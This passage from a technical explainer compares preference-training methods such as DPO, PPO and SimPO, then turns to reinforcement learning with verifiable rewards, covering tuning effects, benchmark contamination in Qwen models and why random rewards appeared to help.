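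Tuning is harder to equalize. A learning rate that suits one method may work badly for another, so it is fairer to put equal effort into tuning each method than to use the same settings for all of them.

Results also depend partly on luck, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral 7B chat model with DPO and three of its variants, using four seeds for each. GPT-4o graded the models on MT-Bench. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

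| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.41 |
| DPO | 7.08 ± 0.06 |
| SimPO | 7.23 ± 0.09 |
| KTO | 7.25 ± 0.07 |
| ORPO | 7.42 ± 0.05 |

On average, SimPO beat DPO by 0.15 points. If someone trained only one model with each method, DPO would beat SimPO about one time in twelve, and SimPO and KTO would be about equally likely to beat each other. None of the four methods improved on the starting model by more than 0.01 points. All four used the same learning rate, so the results don't show each method's best performance.

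### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why models trained with DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks when companies had used PPO to build the most successful assistants, ChatGPT and Claude. DPO may have been the better method, or academic groups may have been running PPO badly.

To test the second possibility, they improved a basic PPO program one step at a time. They trained CodeLlama 34B, a programming model, on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

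| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

An advantage measures how much better an answer turned out than the value model predicted, and normalizing puts advantages on a common scale. With larger batches, each update uses more than the original 64 answers. In the last PPO step, the reference model slowly moves toward the model being trained, so the penalty no longer ties the trained model to its starting point.

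On the introductory problems, DPO scored 16 points higher than basic PPO, but PPO with all three changes scored 10 points higher than DPO. A team that tested only basic PPO would therefore have reported that DPO was better. The DPO run used the same test cases to label five programs per problem as right or wrong, and its training pairs came from those labels.

PPO also did better than DPO in conversation. Xu and colleagues used each method to train Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model won 42% of comparisons and the DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties. On a second dataset, SafeRLHF, the PPO model's answers were more helpful, and 99.5% of them were safe, compared with 95.8% of the DPO model's.

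The most extreme result came from CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of them and the PPO model 22.4%. The DPO model solved none because it had started writing meaningless fragments of code. A score of zero looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method. The paper's main text reports tests of PPO's settings one by one but describes no similar search for DPO.

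Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO beat the other alignment methods in every case. It did beat DPO throughout, but with the smallest CodeLlama model it solved slightly fewer introductory problems than SFT alone (29.4% against 30.0%). The study is strong evidence that poor tuning can make PPO look worse than DPO, as may well have happened in the original DPO paper. It is weaker evidence about the size of PPO's advantage.

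### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues asked how much each component of preference training contributes. Most of the group worked at the Allen Institute for AI, and one co-author, Lambert, had helped popularize DPO through Zephyr and Tülu 2. The researchers started every run from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model after SFT and averaged scores from 11 benchmarks across six categories.

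"Unpacking DPO and PPO" first compared 14 preference datasets by running DPO on each. The SFT model averaged 56.8 before DPO. Afterward, the average ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The Chatbot Arena result was low mostly because safety scores collapsed. Scores for factual knowledge stayed within about a point of one another, so DPO did little to teach the model new facts.

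DPO on half a million answer pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 56.6 to 67.4. The pairs have no known link to TruthfulQA, so leaked test questions are probably not the only reason DPO can raise the score. DPO on a sample of about 61,000 of the same pairs had no such effect.

Then they compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO used.

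| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO in every comparison, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points (p < 0.05). Its advantage was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while DPO scored 2.5 points higher on truthfulness. The PPO models also wrote out their reasoning more often when solving math problems, which may explain part of their gain.

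Changing the labels also raised DPO's average by 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues did this by averaging UltraFeedback's separate ratings, as Argilla had done for Notus, instead of using its overall rating. For many small teams, that would be much cheaper than switching to PPO.

A larger reward model was better at choosing among answers but improved PPO only slightly. The group had the SFT model write 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model choose one. This raised scores by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But when they used the same reward models for PPO, the larger one improved the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

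PPO can also train on prompts that have no stored answers. With the large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO reached 62% accuracy, compared with 46% after SFT. Adding math and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average.

Ivison and colleagues rank data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts. This ranking depends partly on what they tried, since 14 datasets naturally differ more than two algorithms do, and some of the datasets were poor. Still, the best dataset beat the median one by 3.8 points, more than five times PPO's average lead over DPO.

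*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later ran DPO on five public datasets with the same training settings, then averaged the results from 14 tests.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO (a dataset named after the method) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
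| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

With the algorithm fixed, the choice of data made a difference of up to 3.8 points and changed what the models were good at. On Llama, the coding dataset raised the score on one programming test by 13 points but lowered ARC, the grade-school science test, by 10. The datasets differ in size, so some of TuluDPO's lead may come from having more pairs. But size isn't the only factor, because the group selected pairs from all five datasets to make a mixture that was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on key benchmarks.

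Djuhera and colleagues also scored the stored answers with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of the pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so some of the recorded preferences that didn't match are probably right. But comparisons of new loss functions on such data may largely measure how well each one handles doubtful labels.

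### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary DPO trains offline, on stored answers, while PPO trains online, on answers the model generates during training. Much of the offline data can therefore be answers the model would rarely give, and the data can leave out mistakes the model often makes.

Xu and colleagues give a small example of how DPO can favor an answer that is absent from its training data. The reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The data contain a single pair, which marks one of the first two answers as better than the other. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the rejected answer's probability is zero. The model could then give the chosen answer 10% of the time and the third answer 90%, because the third answer doesn't appear in the loss. PPO's penalty for departing from the reference model would rule this out, because the reference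 model never gives the third answer.

They also tested the difference on Llama 2 7B, using SafeRLHF. All the runs below started from the same SFT model, which they had trained on safe answers. For the online runs, that model generated new answers, a reward model labeled them, and they trained it with DPO on the new pairs. Later rounds repeated this with the latest model. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a public model.

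| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO on its own answers, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on its own answers, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The first two rows share a loss and a starting model, so most of the 15-point gain in safety probably came from using the model's own answers. The labels also changed, from the dataset's own to the reward model's, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect. Filtering the stored pairs also helped. Offline DPO reached 95.8% when the group dropped pairs whose two answers had the same safety label. Online DPO became as safe as PPO but remained far less helpful, so training on the model's own answers did not close the whole gap.

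An online method can generate far more pairs than anyone wants to pay to label, so only some of them can be labeled. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared labeling the pairs expected to be most informative with labeling pairs chosen at random. Its selection method took the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, this method did not consistently improve win rate over random choice, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long.

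Careful selection of pairs did prevent some training collapses. On the harmlessness task, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks when a safety model labeled random pairs, because training collapsed on some seeds. With selected pairs, its benchmark scores hardly changed. Stronger models benefited much less from selection. Win rates also need a second check, because with a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting model while losing over 10 points on the benchmarks.

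Yao and colleagues found a larger benefit from selecting training data. Their Mistral model generated about 54,000 answers, and three AI evaluators rated them for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. The group kept only the 1,871 answers that all three rated clearly good or clearly bad. KTO training on these answers gave an MT-Bench score of 7.50, compared with 7.10 for the same number of randomly chosen answers. On a stronger Llama model, the filtered data did not improve the MT-Bench score.

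These results don't necessarily conflict. Yao and colleagues rated every answer and discarded the doubtful cases, which made their training labels more reliable. Oh and colleagues tested whether predicting which pairs will be useful can reduce the labeling needed.

### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO's loss. Four variants come up again and again, and each changes something different.

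IPO sets a target for how far the chosen answer should pull ahead of the rejected one:

$$\text{loss} = \Bigl(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Bigr)^2$$

As before, Δ(y) is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. The setting τ (tau) determines the target gap between Δ for the chosen answer and Δ for the rejected one. When τ is 0.1, the target is 5. If the chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, IPO's loss is zero and this pair has no further effect. DPO would keep widening the gap, which can lead to overfitting.

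KTO trains on single answers labeled good or bad, so it does not need pairs. Training raises or lowers each answer's probability relative to a running average. This suits products that collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. ORPO drops the reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the odds of the chosen answer are not much higher than those of the rejected one.

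SimPO also works without a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noticed that after DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. This average matters because it is close to what guides a model when it writes. They therefore put it directly into the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p(y_l) - \gamma\Bigr)$$

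Here |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and γ (gamma) is the lead that the chosen answer should have. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −45. The rejected answer is more probable in total, but the chosen one has the higher average log-probability per token, −0.8 against −0.9. If β is 2, this difference of 0.1 becomes a lead of 0.2. If γ is 0.5, the expression in parentheses is −0.3 and the loss is 0.85. Training will increase the lead because it is below γ.

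### Why SimPO can win one table and lose another

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and other variants on AlpacaEval 2, using length-controlled win rates. They followed Zephyr's recipe with Mistral 7B and tuned every method. SimPO reached 21.5% and DPO 15.1%, while IPO, KTO and ORPO all fell below DPO. On a Llama 3 8B chat model, SimPO reached 44.7% and DPO 40.3%. The 6.4-point gap on Mistral is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. On MT-Bench, however, GPT-4 scored the SimPO and DPO versions of Mistral equally, at 7.3.

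*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu et al., February 2026) reported the opposite order, with DPO scoring higher than SimPO on both Llama 3 8B (9.37% to 6.77%) and Mistral 7B (5.14% to 4.30%).

Both tables can be correct. Pang and colleagues tested the models that SimPO's developers released, but they generated new answers and used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Both models had much lower win rates under GPT-4.1, whose ratings apparently depended on different qualities in the answers. Chance also plays a part. With 805 prompts, the 0.84-point gap on Mistral is very weak evidence of a difference, and by a rough calculation the 2.6-point gap on Llama is borderline.

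The ranking also changes within the newer paper. By the ordinary win rate, SimPO leads on Mistral, 5.47% to 4.72%. It also leads on the Llama 3 chat model, 24.68% to 19.53%, as it did in the original paper. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on a smaller preference dataset, SimPO got 7.07% and DPO 2.90%. SimPO therefore beats DPO for some combinations of model, data and judge, but not for others.

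Human votes give some support to SimPO, though not to its loss function alone. SimPO's developers trained Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model with the method, but they also used a stronger reward model to label the preference pairs. The resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, it rose from 36th place to 25th, a real but much less dramatic improvement.

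### How much the settings matter

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) could not reproduce SimPO's lead. It reports that DPO beat SimPO in every experiment, but on the smallest model SimPO's win rate peaked higher, at about 37% compared with 16% for DPO. The results are more useful as a warning that settings can affect such comparisons.

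They trained each model for five epochs at three values of β, and two AI judges compared its answers with those of the model it started from. For Llama 3.2 1B with β at 0.01, DPO's length-controlled win rate fell from about 44.7% to 11.8% during training. Even the first figure is below 50%, so DPO had made the model worse from the start. With β at 0.05, DPO reached 51.4%. On Llama 3 8B, however, the best β was 0.01, at 64.5%.

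A low β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At a β of 0.01, the chosen answer has to gain 100 units of log-probability on the rejected one before the margin in DPO's loss reaches 1, compared with 20 units at 0.05. The lower value can therefore push a small model very far from the reference.

A common check during training would not have revealed the problem. Najafi and Fyshe measured how often, on validation pairs, the model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. By this measure, 0.01 was the best value for every model. A model can thus get better at telling good answers in a dataset from bad ones while its own answers get worse.

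Because these settings matter so much, a new method can easily beat an untuned DPO baseline. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove this advantage. They compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, and tested at least six values of β and four learning rates. ORPO normally has no separate SFT stage and no β of this kind, and adding both improved it.

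After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important factor was whether a loss used the difference between the two answers' scores or treated each answer separately. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO use the difference, and they generally did better. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this is because some prompts shift the scores of all their answers. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that shift, much as Z cancels in the derivation of DPO.

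The tests covered Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they provide much broader evidence than a single win on AlpacaEval 2. The results also suggest that many papers report improvements over DPO because researchers had a strong incentive to find good settings for their new method and less reason to keep tuning DPO once it was behind.

### When correct preferences lead DPO astray

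DPO may fall short even with good settings and correct labels. Its derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities for its answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) examined what DPO does in that case in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. In statistics, a misspecified model is one that cannot represent the truth it is supposed to estimate.

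They proved that DPO looks for the reward function, among those the model can express, that best fits the recorded preferences:

$$\min_r \; \sum_{y,\,y'} n(y, y')\; \text{KL}\bigl(P^*(y \text{ beats } y') \,\|\, P_r(y \text{ beats } y')\bigr)$$

P* is the true chance that people prefer answer y to answer y', P_r is the chance implied by the reward r, and KL measures how far apart the two are. n(y, y') is the number of times the two answers are compared in the data. These counts matter only when no reward fits every comparison perfectly, in which case DPO sacrifices accuracy on rare comparisons to fit the common ones.

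The example has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model initially gives each answer a third of the time. It has only one adjustable parameter, θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making A more likely therefore makes B less likely.

Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, so DPO raises θ until the model's implicit rewards for A and C are the right distance apart. This also lowers the probability of B, the best answer. With β at 2, the numbers work out as follows:

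| | True reward | Before training | Mostly A against C | Mostly A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 33% | 51% | 25% |
| Answer B | 3 | 33% | 19% | 42% |
| Answer C | 1 | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.09 |

Every preference in the data is correct, but in the first case training makes the model worse. Neither more data with the same mix of comparisons nor a better optimizer would help. RLHF increases the average reward of the answers the model actually gives, so it avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate, though in practice reward models have errors.

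A model with one parameter is an extreme case, and the general analysis applies most directly when β is large and the model stays close to its starting point. The argument proves that the failure can happen, but doesn't show how often it happens in a model with billions of parameters.

The proposed solution, AuxDPO, gives every training answer an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the model can't express. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. A 14-point gain on a knowledge test is surprising when the training data are preferences about chat answers, and some of it could come from a change in how the model presents its answers. Djuhera and colleagues found that DPO on the same kind of data changed a Llama model's MMLU-Pro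 score by only 0.3 points.

The theory makes the choice of pairs more important for developers. If Zephyr's team had always rejected the worst answer instead of a random one, the different mix of comparisons might have led DPO to produce a different model, even with flawless ratings. Developers can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons between answers that their own model often gives. They also need to test the model's answers after training, because DPO's loss can fall while those answers get worse.

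## What developers adopted, from DPO to reinforcement learning

Developers' own training recipes are another source of evidence about DPO. A company that picks a poor method for its main model wastes computation and ends up with a weaker product, and it can try the alternatives on private tests first. A published recipe therefore deserves more weight than a leaderboard position, although it often leaves out what else the developer tried.

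### DPO in published recipes

By 2024, large developers were using DPO too. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 among the models trained with it. Meta's choice is the most informative of the three because the company had trained Llama 2's chat models with RLHF and already knew how to run reinforcement learning. It also kept training reward models for Llama 3, so it can't have switched to DPO just to avoid training them.

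Lambert accepts that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO in controlled studies. He thinks developers still choose DPO because it is simple and lets them try new training data quickly.

In his 2026 course, Lambert asks why DPO now comes up so rarely, especially with the most capable models. Yet the newest recipes he lists, from the second half of 2025, all still include it. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 apply DPO to written-out reasoning after SFT. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combines it with Binary Classifier Optimization, a related method, in a single offline stage on data scored by a reward model. Liquid AI's LFM2 uses DPO on answers, some of them newly generated, then finishes with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on whether an answer passes an automatic check.

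These developers changed DPO as well as its place in the pipeline. LFM2 uses a length-normalized version, which divides each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a chosen answer by 0.02. In ordinary DPO, this adds 8 to the difference inside the brackets if the answer has 400 tokens, but only 2 if it has 100. After dividing by the number of tokens, it adds 0.02 in both cases, so long answers no longer have this advantage.

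The preference data changed too. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute relied on delta learning, the finding that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them. In Lambert's example, the chosen answers come from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer will nearly always be better, so a developer could build such pairs without needing a judge to compare them. This fits Zephyr's ablation, in which learning from contrasts helped but imitating the best answers did not.

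### How much a recipe proves

The recipes are good evidence that DPO is still useful as one stage among several. They are weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, because a developer may choose it to save money or engineering time. They also don't show how much of the final quality comes from DPO, unless the developer tested the model without that stage.

Developers' choices are also not independent of one another. The Allen Institute made Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and Hugging Face made Zephyr and SmolLM3. Both organizations had the code and the experience, so using DPO again was natural. Nvidia and Liquid AI had less of a stake in DPO's reputation.

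In his course, Lambert concludes that DPO can produce a solid model but that the best models need other methods. He thinks DPO helps most when a model has learned from many different teacher models, and that most large laboratories have the resources to use methods with higher peak performance. He presents these views as hypotheses. Since closed developers publish little about their training, outsiders can't check how many still use DPO, or whether those that dropped it had tested it fairly.

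### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Lambert recalls that working on DPO in 2024 felt as exciting as working on reinforcement learning did in 2025. By then, public attention had moved to RLVR. Tülu 3 used RLVR in 2024, but the method became famous in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1.

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Most public projects used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

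$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the answer's probability up or down. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO needs no value model, so it takes less compute to run than PPO.

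Many groups tried the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, especially the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and reported large gains in mathematics. Some of the results were surprising given how the models were trained. One group used a single training example, another trained without correct answers by rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer, and several rewarded the model's confidence in its own answers.

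### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how bad a reward could be and still improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
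|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the smallest gain is far too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The ranking of the bad rewards is less certain. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published in late May 2025 by Lambert, one of the co-authors, gave preliminary gains of 15.8 points for the coin-toss reward and 19.8 for the box reward.

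The wrong answers in the third row were ones the model already tended to give, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct. Rewarding them could therefore still encourage mostly sound reasoning, whereas a coin toss carries no information about the answer.

The group then repeated the experiment on eight more models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the bad rewards, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse. For OLMo, only rewarding correct answers gave significant gains. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods, one based on a single example and the other on majority votes. Both worked on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did not help the other families.

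### A habit of writing code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write Python code in its answers explains part of this difference. It did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. During training with bad rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%.

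To test whether the code was helping, Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. So a reward that only pushed models toward writing code would look very effective on Qwen and harmful on Llama.

The habit of writing code can't explain the whole gain. When a coin toss determined the reward, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this rise would have brought overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for less than half of the reported gain. And when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model still improved just as much on MATH-500. They suggest that less repetition may also have helped.

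### Low starting scores

Some of the gain probably reflects ability the model had before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their starting scores with Qwen's official results and with standardized evaluations. Most of the papers' starting scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested with suitable prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing.

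In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, first released in July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the prompt format as a specific cause. The Qwen base models did much worse when questions were put in the official chat template, which they had not been trained on. When trained with a coin toss as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly returned to the score it could already reach without the template. As with Neural-Chat's gain on DROP, the training had largely taught the model to handle the test's format.

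### Truncated problems

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test questions. To find out, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often the models succeeded. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
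| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and solved it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On truncated problems from LiveMathBench, whose questions are newer than the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell to 2%.

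Exact completions are much stronger evidence of a leak than the readings that leaderboard users relied on in 2023, because a model can hardly guess the exact wording of half a problem. The newer tests serve as a control, since a model that was just good at completing math problems should have done well on them too. Lambert had suspected in May that Qwen's developers trained on test questions with the numbers changed. That may have happened, but the exact completions suggest that the original questions were also in the data.

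### Fresh arithmetic

To test whether a leak explained why the bad rewards worked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps each and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems.

The answers were often long decimals, which the model almost never got exactly right. A reward of 0 or 1 would have taught it very little, so the reward for correctness measured how close it came:

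$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\Bigl(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\Bigr)$$

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true one. The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the true answer is 50 and the model's answer is 50.4, the absolute error lowers the reward by 0.2 and the relative error lowers it by 0.004, leaving a reward of about 0.80.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which shrank on the longer problems, while a reward for being wrong quickly ruined the model's performance.

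Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main reason bad rewards had seemed to work. The evidence supports this, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are pure calculation with awkward decimals, and the best strategy for them may not be one that Qwen already uses often. A cleaner comparison would have used new problems written in the style of MATH-500, much as Zhang and colleagues used GSM1k to check GSM8K.

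The AIME results in *Spurious Rewards* support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, which Qwen had partly memorized, random and wrong rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training cutoff, spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

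### Why a coin toss could do anything

A leak explains why the model had answers to recall, but not why a random reward would make it recall them more often. On average, a random reward should raise the probability of any answer as often as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round, usually to between 80% and 120% of its old value.

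When a token's probability is above the upper limit, a good reward no longer pushes it up, but a bad one still pushes it down. Below the lower limit, rewards can only push it up. On average, random rewards therefore pull the probability back whenever it strays outside the limits. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and training pulls it back from either side. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so the only pull is upward. Random rewards can thus strengthen whatever the model already does with high confidence, such as writing code or reciting a memorized solution.

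When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains. Their February 2026 revision makes clipping the main explanation for those gains, whereas the first version left the mechanism open.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. That calculation doesn't settle the matter, because the rest of the signal is random and largely cancels out over many steps, while a small consistent bias adds up. The accuracy results are better evidence against the explanation, since accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, though single runs with random rewards vary a lot.

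Chen and colleagues also found that random rewards helped a Llama model trained on R1's answers. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not gain in the same way. They conclude that strong models benefit and that contamination is not the cause. But they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both this Llama's base model and its teacher. The smaller Qwen model's failure shows that contamination isn't enough for random rewards to work, but the Llama result leaves open whether it is necessary.

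Their theory of why strong models benefit is also incomplete. It measures the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct answers should have received but didn't. If c of G answers are correct, the expected damage is

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

The damage is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct, and 1.75 when 14 are. The same formula gives the total advantage that accurate rewards would have provided, so random rewards destroy the whole signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. A strong model has a smaller signal to lose, which may explain why its training is steadier but not why it improves.

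### Replies from 2026

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation with evidence from Qwen's internals. It traces the recall of stored solutions to particular layers and reports that strengthening or weakening parts of those layers raises or lowers the performance that comes from contamination.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that leaks are not the whole explanation. It used synthetic arithmetic problems to test two checkpoints that OLMo 2's developers had saved during training and published. One came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused data. Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write answers, gave the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same material, with 16 runs per combination.

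| Checkpoint in training | Who wrote the answers | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint improved more from the same answers and rewards, so answer quality can't be the only factor. Something about the model itself made it easier to improve. The problems were synthetic, so the model can't simply have memorized their answers, although the extra training data may have included similar problems.

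The 80% figure is unrepresentative. That run gained 66.5 points, which by itself adds 4.2 points to the average of the 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Someone who tried random rewards once would most likely have seen no effect, but publishing only the best of 16 runs would have made them look very effective.

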